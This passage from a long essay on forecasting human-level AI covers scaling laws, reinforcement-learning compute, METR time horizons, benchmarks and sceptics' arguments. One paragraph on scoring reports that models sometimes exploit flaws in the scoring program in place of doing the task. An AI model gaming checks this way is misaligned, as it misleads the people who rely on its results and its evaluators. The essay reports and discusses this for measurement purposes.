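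To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same amount of compute as DeepMind had used for Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

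Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now often train smaller models on far more text per parameter, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

The 2022 formula had an error of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from the colours of dots in a published graph and found that the formula didn't fit it. The program that fitted the constants had stopped too early, and rounding had made things worse. With the corrected constants, and with model size and text growing in the right proportion,

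excess error ∝ (training compute)^−0.18

where excess error is the part above the floor. Ten times as much compute now cuts the excess by 34%, and halving it takes about 49 times as much. For a model that starts at Chinchilla's size, the two formulas give:

| Increase in training compute | Total error left, 2020 formula | Excess error left, corrected formula | Total error, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
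| None | 100% | 100% | 1.97 |
| 10-fold | 89% | 66% | 1.92 |
| 100-fold | 79% | 44% | 1.89 |
| 1,000-fold | 71% | 29% | 1.86 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 50% | 9% | 1.83 |

The excess loss falls quickly, but the total barely changes because Chinchilla was already close to the estimated floor. It is hard to know how close, because the original fit put the floor at 1.69 and the corrected one puts it at 1.82. The difference of about 0.12 is nearly as large as Chinchilla's excess loss under the corrected formula, which is 0.16.

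The bottom row also depends on developers finding enough text. A million times the compute requires roughly a thousand times the text, or 1.4 quadrillion tokens, but estimates put all usable public text at a few hundred trillion.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local fits rather than universal theorems, because different experiments give different slopes. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that standard language models still followed approximate power laws over the compute budgets tested. Forecasts for budgets thousands of times larger have much less support.

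### From prediction error to abilities

A lower limit on prediction error doesn't limit a model's abilities, because the average error doesn't show what the model has learned. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on getting a step in a proof right, and training raises the probability of the correct token from 1% to 90%. The error on that token falls by ln 90, or about 4.5, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.0045. Slightly better guesses about commas could lower the average by the same amount. By the corrected formula, ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers it by about twelve times as much. A model could therefore go from nearly useless to fairly reliable at proofs with almost no visible change in its average error.

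Long tasks make abilities even harder to predict. If a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets 95% of steps right finishes 8% of its attempts. At 99% it finishes 61%, and at 99.9% it finishes 95%. Someone who counted only completed tasks would see a sudden new ability, although the model had been improving steadily at each step.

It is difficult to answer the sceptic with scaling laws alone. They show that extra compute improves a model's predictions at a known rate, but forecasting human-level AI requires knowing which tasks the model will be able to do. To forecast that, researchers have to fit curves to task results directly.

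### Learning from success and failure

Developers have had some success with reinforcement learning, which they use heavily to teach models to reason. The model tries to solve problems, and training makes its successful attempts more likely. This is closer to blind search than ordinary training is, because the only feedback on a long answer may be whether it was right or wrong. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem and gets 16 attempts, it has a 1.6% chance of at least one success to learn from. Developers therefore train the model on text first, until it succeeds often enough.

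Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to measure how such training improves with compute. For a fixed model and fixed data, the results followed an S-curve:

gain = greatest possible gain ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the amount that gives half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. If B is 1, ten times C_mid gives 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times gives 99%, so compute beyond that adds almost nothing.

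In the researchers' longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second. The performance ceiling depended on the method, and their best method levelled off at about 61% on mathematics problems kept out of training. Using 32-bit numbers in the network's final layer had raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, so the short number formats that make AI chips fast can reduce performance when used in some parts of the calculation. Larger models also had higher ceilings.

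However, the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that such curves predicted mathematics results accurately up to about twice the compute, but were less reliable for coding and planning. The researchers trained models from two families, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both families got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

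They also looked at whether the models had learned anything new. On most mathematics tests, the trained models were better on the first try but solved fewer problems than the originals when each had 1,024 tries. In those cases, training seems to have made the models favour some of the methods they already had and neglect others.

The result was different on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the original Qwen model rarely solved. Training raised its first-try success rate from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its success rate within 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%. In a separate comparison, about 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that didn't appear in any of 16 answers from the original. That is weak evidence of new reasoning, since a larger sample from the original might have included the same approach.

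### Thinking for longer

Developers can also spend more computing power on each answer by letting the model write a longer chain of reasoning. This comes close to Walsh's fast dog, a mind that gets more time to think but is otherwise unchanged, and it works if training has already taught the model to use the time. AlphaGo Zero's network, for example, had a rating of 3,055 when it chose moves without looking ahead and 5,185 when it could search.

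In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord used benchmark data from OpenAI to compare using more compute for reinforcement learning with using more to generate answers. He found that reinforcement learning typically needed 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from using 100 times as much to generate answers. In a summary, *How well does RL scale*, he attributes most of the benefit of reinforcement learning to longer chains of reasoning, and only a small part to better answers of the same length.

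If he is right, more reinforcement learning will soon be too expensive for developers to rely on. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning took 3.75% as much compute as the earlier training for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from early 2025. Increasing it 10,000-fold would take 375 times as much compute as the earlier training. Longer answers avoid that expense, but users pay for them every time, whereas a developer pays for training once. If an answer costs 10 cents and a reinforcement learning run costs $1 million, making every answer 100 times as long adds $9.90 to each one. The equivalent training would cost $10 billion, so it would be cheaper only after about a billion answers.

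Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, agrees that longer reasoning is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already do. But it says that the data on reinforcement learning are thin, and that the methods have probably become much more efficient since the OpenAI models that Ord studied. The cost of reaching a given level of ability also falls quickly. And Ord's ratio doesn't apply when training makes a model capable of tasks that it couldn't otherwise do with any amount of thinking time.

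### Do general methods win?

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that AI researchers keep underestimating computing power. They repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power, above all search and learning, did better in the long run. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

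Rodney Brooks answered within days that people were still contributing their own ideas. In image recognition, for instance, they had designed networks that could recognise an object wherever it appeared in a picture, so the networks didn't have to learn this from scratch.

The transformer supports both the view that progress comes from more compute and the view that it comes from new ideas. Researchers had to invent it, but as Sutton would expect, the best idea was one that made good use of more compute. The transformer's advantage over older networks grows with scale, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts that advantage at 10 to 50 times for large models.

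Such a method is also easier to recognise after someone has thought of it. Khatri and colleagues found that some reinforcement learning methods looked better than others at small compute budgets but were worse at large ones. They could often spot this early in a training run, but only for existing methods. If today's methods level off below human ability, human-level AI will require a better one, and no scaling law can predict when someone will find it.

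## What AI systems can do now compared with people

Researchers can also compare AI systems with people directly by giving both the same work. If a system finds a software fault that would take a skilled engineer four hours to find, the result shows what the system can do, whether better chips, bigger budgets or better algorithms made it possible. It is hard to choose work that both can attempt on equal terms and that somebody can score.

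### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known comparison of this kind is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It works like this:

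1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long.
2. A model attempts the same tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it gets six runs at each task, and a program scores the results.
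3. METR fits a curve that predicts the success rate from the logarithm of the human time, t:

 success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

4. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other constant, k, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

A LessWrong user, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's original figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points put k at about 0.8, and the curve then gives GPT-5 roughly one chance in four on a task that takes a person eight hours. It reaches 99% only for tasks of about half a minute. That last figure is only what the formula implies, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, which would take many more very short tasks to measure. Still, someone who needs nearly every result to be right will find the model much less useful than someone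 who can discard half of them.

A model's time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the model can work on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times, not as doing a thousand-hour task. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

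### From four minutes to a working week

METR (2026) recalculated its horizons in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks. The first five rows below come from that update, and the last two from later measurements:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
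| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 to 3 hours 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised recent values by up to about 20%, which is small compared with the ranges. The horizon grew at least 270-fold, or about eight doublings, in the three years from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview.

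METR then ran out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new results on longer, more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays figures from The Information that put recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at tasks that take a person about a working week, with that length doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are again estimates.

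METR's time horizons depend heavily on these human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (November 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in the human times. An error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting those attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, so the growth rate is much more certain than the horizons themselves. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the long tasks would then be longer than they appear. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

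The scores also depend on how cheating is scored. A model sometimes exploits a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR searches for such runs with software and by hand, and several reviewers then decide how to score them. Because there are so few long tasks, their decisions can change the result. Suppose a model passes 16 of 31 long tasks but cheats on four of those 16. Its success rate is 52% if those four count as passes and 39% if they count as failures.

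Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. So going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For longer tasks, the curve is close to METR's straight line, so the finding mostly affects how impressive the early part of the trend looks.

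METR's tasks also leave out most kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found that time horizons grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length, though the data were often less reliable. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

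### How soon would a model do a month's work?

A full-time job takes about 167 hours a month. Getting there from 16 hours requires

log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

and the time this takes depends on which part of the past one extends. METR's January data give a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023. Over the whole period from 2019 it is 196 days. The last column starts from the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which the writer and investor Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives as 4 hours.

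| Doubling time | Days from 16 to 167 hours, at 50% success | Days from 4 to 167 hours, at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 300 | 480 |
| 131 days | 440 | 710 |
| 196 days | 660 | 1,060 |

The wait, counted from spring 2026, is between ten months and almost three years, depending on the doubling time and the success rate. If the human times are off by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the wait is longer or shorter by 1.2 doubling times, or between 110 and 240 days.

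The growth rate could also change. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. A doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so if The Information's figure is right, the slowdown hadn't begun by November.

### Mathematics, exam questions and unfamiliar games

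FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. The human comparison rests on the judgement of the mathematicians who wrote the problems, since nobody has timed a representative group of specialists on them. When the set launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 and had then solved the last problem still unsolved by any AI. Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models.

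The correction addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, so some early failures may have been due to faulty problems, though these can't explain a rise from 5% to 98%. The result is strong evidence of ability at a kind of mathematics that few people can do. But someone else chose each problem and already knew that it had a definite answer. Mathematicians, by contrast, spend much of their time working out which questions are worth asking, and they have to convince others with a proof.

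Humanity's Last Exam covers many more subjects. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 2,500 questions from specialists in over a hundred fields, and rejected questions that the leading models of the time could answer. This is partly why every model tested scored below 10% when the exam launched in January 2025. Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro that November, and later models have scored higher. No person could answer more than a small part of the exam, so a model can outscore every individual while doing worse than each specialist in their own field. The answer key isn't fully reliable. FutureHouse, a research organisation, found in 2025 that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it checked. A high score would show wide knowledge and good reasoning on short questions with known answers.

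ARC-AGI-3 is a test that requires almost no knowledge. It consists of small games without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

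On the same day, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The lower score comes from the Foundation's standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike. The higher one comes from a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. A person who keeps notes during a game is still the one who solves it, though a sceptic can say that engineers supplied part of the model's ability. The lower score is the right one for comparing models. Because customers buy the model together with such software, the higher score gives a better idea of what a complete system can do. The games are tiny worlds with a fixed goal, where mistakes do no harm, and the Foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

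The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-6 Astra 166. No score corresponds to a capable person, so a forecaster can't extend the trend to estimate when AI will reach human level. The index ranks models fairly well, but ten points may mean a small change in usefulness at one place on the scale and a very large one at another.

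Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to METR's own estimates. This agreement is limited evidence of broader progress, because both measures consist largely of tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI found that progress on several such measures sped up around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

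### Success rates inside AI companies

OpenAI has begun to publish how often its agents complete the research tasks that its own staff give them. These are real jobs, with missing context and unclear instructions. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Fitting METR's formula to them, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths, gives a rough time horizon for each date:

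| | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

OpenAI's results give some support to both enthusiasts and sceptics. METR's tasks suggest a 50% horizon of a working week, and OpenAI's is a small fraction of that. But it grew 2.6-fold in about seven months, doubling every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon hardly changed, though it is less certain than the 50% horizon because it is far shorter than the two-hour tasks at the lower end of the data.

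Naam, who takes the sceptical side, used more detailed data and allowed for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI at 80% success, and about nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who have never seen the project before. An expert who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster, so a task that METR counts as ten hours long could take the expert one hour. The remaining factor of three or four is probably because METR's tasks are tidier. METR found that its agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of a program checking part of it.

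The agents' success also varied with the type of work. They succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. OpenAI warns that staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the figures understate the progress.

AI seems to be speeding up AI research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has become very roughly twice as fast, though Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

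### Effects on output and profits

If AI systems could replace capable people in most office work, companies should be producing much more. So far, AI has increased the work that goes into products more than the output of finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

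A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while the rest stays the same. Output then rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8) ≈ 1.3

The other 64% includes deciding what to build, testing it and getting people to agree. An AI that could do nearly all intellectual work would speed up those parts too, so the small rise in releases is some evidence that the systems people were using couldn't do that much. The downloads are weaker evidence about ability, because people may not want more apps.

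McKinsey's August 2026 survey found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Profit is a poor measure of what AI can do, because if every firm in an industry gets the same tool, competition may force them to pass most of the savings on to customers. Surveys also lag behind the technology, and this one came out before GPT-6 Astra.

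### Judgement and physical work

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two at the top of its capabilities index, on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

METR found something similar when it added tasks that need judgement. It asked models to design new AI tests that its researchers could use, but the researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving, though. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar".

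Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, describes the same weakness in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" that. He asked it for an original research paper, and it chose a question about company registration fees, found the data and wrote the analysis. He thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it was 182 pages long, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. The model hadn't registered its plans in advance as he had asked, and nobody has fully checked the results.

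Mollick also told Fable to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year. Its plan would have impressed him if a team of his MBA students had written it. But he stopped the experiment before the launch, partly because he worried that the business would take customers' money without giving them anything good in return. So the experiment didn't test whether the model can run a business for a year.

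This standard of human-level AI covers only intellectual work, but physical tasks show how far ability carries over from one kind of task to another. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 also did better than most AI systems built to control robots, though it is known mainly for writing and coding. It still fails more than a third of the test, and a simulation is easier than the child's messy bedroom that was William Uther's example of work no robot could do.

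### Marcus, LeCun and Narayanan

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, still denied in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. One of his main complaints is that language models are unreliable. A model may do a task well many times and then fail at a similar one for no obvious reason, so somebody has to keep checking its work. A recent result supports this complaint. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis on all five attempts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). If every question were equally hard, this would mean about 91% correct on each attempt. An employer would soon dismiss a human analyst who made errors at that rate and couldn't identify them.

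Ajeya Cotra gives the best reply in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Narayanan. She thinks models may be unreliable because one or two of their abilities are still below human level, especially noticing and correcting their own mistakes. If so, improving those abilities would make models more reliable at everything, and developers wouldn't have to remove errors task by task. METR's data fit this so far, since horizons at 80% success have grown about as fast as horizons at 50%. The OpenAI figures fit it less well. Mollick's experience also suggests that self-correction remains weak, because Fable hadn't noticed its mistakes but could fix them in minutes once he pointed them out.

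Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He argues that text contains too little of what people know about the physical world. A four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text, and has learned from it how objects move and what happens when they fall. LeCun wants systems that learn to predict the world itself and use those predictions to plan. He has also argued that a model producing one token after another will eventually make a mistake and stray from a correct answer.

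Reasoning models often go back and correct a step, or run a program to test it, and they could hardly complete tasks that take people days without recovering from some mistakes. This weakens LeCun's argument about mistakes, which assumes that a model can't recover from them. His argument about text has weakened too, because developers now train models on images and on the results of the models' own actions, and Fable's robot score suggests that this can produce some physical skill. LeCun could reasonably answer that such systems are no longer pure language models, but then his claim would have little bearing on whether the systems companies build will reach the human level.

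Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks the need for real-world experience limits how fast AI can improve. To book travel reliably, for example, an AI system has to encounter the odd cases that come up with real airlines and customers, and learn from its failures. Collecting that experience takes time, and people don't want to be the test subjects when mistakes are expensive. This would explain why AI does so well at mathematics and code, where a program can try a million times at no risk.

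Cotra answered that skills might transfer. A model that practises on enough games, programs and simulations might need only 10,000 examples of real legal work instead of 10 million. Narayanan agreed that this would count strongly against his view. Cotra asked whether he would also reconsider if a general assistant worked out of the box and could send emails and book flights well enough for people to want to use it, and he said that would be a big shift. The most convincing evidence he himself suggested was a real-world skill that developers had produced almost entirely in the laboratory. RoboDojo comes close to that, but its robot and surroundings are both simulated. Eighteen months later, transfer seems to work better than Narayanan expected, but his distinction between mistakes with minor consequences and those with serious ones still predicts quite well where AI agents succeed.

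### What extending the trend assumes

AI systems now match or surpass capable people on many intellectual tasks with a clear goal, all the necessary information and a result that someone can check. Some of these tasks take people days, and some are mathematics problems that only specialists can attempt. This ability is a large part of human-level AI, and no system had it in 2020. Nobody has shown AI working as reliably as a capable employee over weeks, judging the quality of work that has no answer key, or learning what an experienced employee knows about a job.

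A forecaster who extends METR's line from a week to a month and then to a year, and concludes that AI will soon do any job, assumes that a 167-hour task in METR's collection is equivalent to a month in a real job. METR can include only tasks that somebody can write down and score, and those are also the tasks that developers can most easily train models to do. Eder reasoned similarly in 1994 when he divided the brain's processing power by a computer's and counted the doublings. Counting doublings of working hours starts from a better measurement, because completed tasks are evidence of ability, unlike transistors.

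Sceptics who expect today's failures at judgement to last are also extrapolating, from even less data. METR has only a few judgement tasks and about a year of results on them, and in that year the best model's performance rose from clearly below the required standard to slightly above it.

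## How far above human level AI could go

If METR's time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to 80,000 hours, a whole working life, in about four years. A system that reached that level wouldn't have to be more intelligent than a person, since forty ordinary people do 80,000 hours of work in a year. Predictions that AI will be a hundred or a thousand times as intelligent as people are even harder to interpret, because the quantity being multiplied is rarely defined.

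### Speed, copies and quality

Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who devised AIXI, distinguishes faster thinking from better thinking in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He points out that people are more intelligent than dogs but don't think any faster.

The effect of faster thinking depends on how fast the thinker is relative to its surroundings. A system that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person does a year's thinking in under nine hours. A week's wait for the result of an experiment is as long for it as 19 years would be for a person. According to Hutter, if a thinker and its surroundings speed up together, only the pace changes. If only the thinker speeds up, it can consider each observation for longer, which should improve its decisions. But it also gets less new information per hour of thought, and at some point more thinking about the same facts probably stops helping.

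The number of copies of an AI system that can run could also become very large. If effective compute grows tenfold a year for ten years, as Genewein and colleagues suppose, then for every copy that can run today, ten billion could run at the end, which is more than the world's population.

The extra copies help more if they make different mistakes. Suppose 101 advisers each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they are identical copies that all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single adviser. Even identical copies can divide up a large job, though.

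Quality of thought can't be expressed as a ratio, because nobody has agreed on a zero or a unit for it. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10 degrees, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Psychologists set the average IQ at 100 and could just as well have chosen 500, so a person with an IQ of 150 isn't one and a half times as intelligent as the average. Adding 1,000 points to every chess rating wouldn't change any predicted results.

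Hutter shows how a change of scale can create an "explosion". Suppose perfect chess scores 1, and a program improves from 0.9 to 0.99, a gain of 10%. If we instead measure 1 ÷ (1 − I), where I is the score, the program goes from 10 to 100. This second number goes to infinity as the program approaches perfect play, although the program hardly plays any better.

Hutter and Shane Legg proposed a scale that runs from zero to one. It averages an agent's performance over all tasks a computer could in principle set, giving simpler tasks more weight. AIXI gets the highest possible score, but no real computer can run AIXI or calculate the scores exactly. Hutter doesn't know where people would fall on this scale, and he doubts they are near the top, though he can't rule it out.

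In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent in 50 years. He asks anyone who believes they did to say what kind of intelligence they mean, and why a system with more of it should be able to do the extraordinary things people predict.

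Superintelligence is clearer when defined by the work a system would do. Genewein and colleagues define it as AI that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, while taking at most about a tenth of the time. This is a much higher bar than outperforming the best individual people, and a system could reach it through speed and numbers as well as better thinking.

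### Why there may be room above people

The human brain evolved under limits that engineers don't face. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, while a data centre can use a gigawatt. According to a comment under the forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, neurons fire roughly 1 to 100 times a second, while chips run through billions of cycles. That comparison exaggerates the difference because billions of neurons work at once, but engineers can build machines that are both parallel and fast.

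Evolution also doesn't select for the most intelligent brain possible. A larger brain needs more food and makes birth more dangerous, so it spreads only if it leads to more surviving children. Brains stop evolving to be larger when these disadvantages outweigh the benefit, and nothing suggests that this happens near the limit of what a mind can do.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern compares animal brains in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. A cat has about 760 million neurons and a person has 86 billion, or 113 times as many. Gwern thinks each added neuron brought less benefit than the one before, but the difference still let people take over the planet and go to the Moon. Elephants have 267 billion neurons, which shows that the number alone doesn't determine intelligence, but also that biology can build brains with more neurons than ours.

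AI also has advantages that don't depend on better thinking. A person needs twenty years to grow up and get an education, whereas a trained AI system can be copied to another computer within minutes, with everything it has learned. Systems of the same design can share what they learn directly. AI systems can also process far more text at once than a person can remember. Genewein and colleagues think these advantages will grow with computing power, and that AI is therefore unlikely to stop near the human level, at least if groups of AI systems are counted. In chess and Go, programs surpassed the best human players and kept improving.

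### What could stop it

Walsh answers that a system could improve itself forever and still not get far. If each improvement is half as large as the last, the total gain never reaches more than a doubling:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

This is correct, but it depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If each gain is 90% as large as the last, starting from the same first step of 1/2, the total approaches 6. If the gains shrink as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total has no upper limit, although it takes more than 12,000 steps to reach 10. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't imply a ceiling, and certainly not one near the human level. Walsh sees no reason to think that people are close to the limit of intelligence, but also little reason to think that the limit must be far above them.

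Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a different objection in a 2017 essay, arguing that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel remembers where it hid thousands of nuts, which few people could do, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. This is a good reason to reject phrases such as "a thousand times human intelligence". But one system can still be better than another without a single scale of intelligence, if it is at least as good at everything that matters and better at some of it. For example, a decathlete who beats you in all ten events is the better athlete under any scoring system. Kelly's essay doesn't settle whether AI could surpass people in this way, but the uneven abilities of current systems show that it hasn't yet.

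Some tasks have a limit that no amount of intelligence can remove. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, by a neuroscientist who admits having little experience with AI risk, lists several. In a chaotic system, for example, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by only 20 days, and by less in the real atmosphere, where small errors grow faster. Better reasoning with the same measurements would help even less. But prediction isn't always necessary, since a thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather.

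Missing information is another limit. A brilliant person who grew up in a rainforest might know every plant there, but wouldn't discover quantum physics. Genewein and colleagues consider it highly improbable that a language model trained only on texts written before Newton would have worked out quantum mechanics, because it would lack the concepts as well as the data.

Experiments take time too. If developing a drug takes ten years, six of them for trials on patients, then an AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need six years. It could run many more trials at once and might choose better drugs to test, but it couldn't shorten a trial by making patients recover faster.

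The forum post concludes that AI will probably get no further than a very intelligent person with all human knowledge. Such an AI would still be superhuman at a great deal of intellectual work, since no one knows more than a small part of medicine, let alone every other field.

### Hard problems and small advantages

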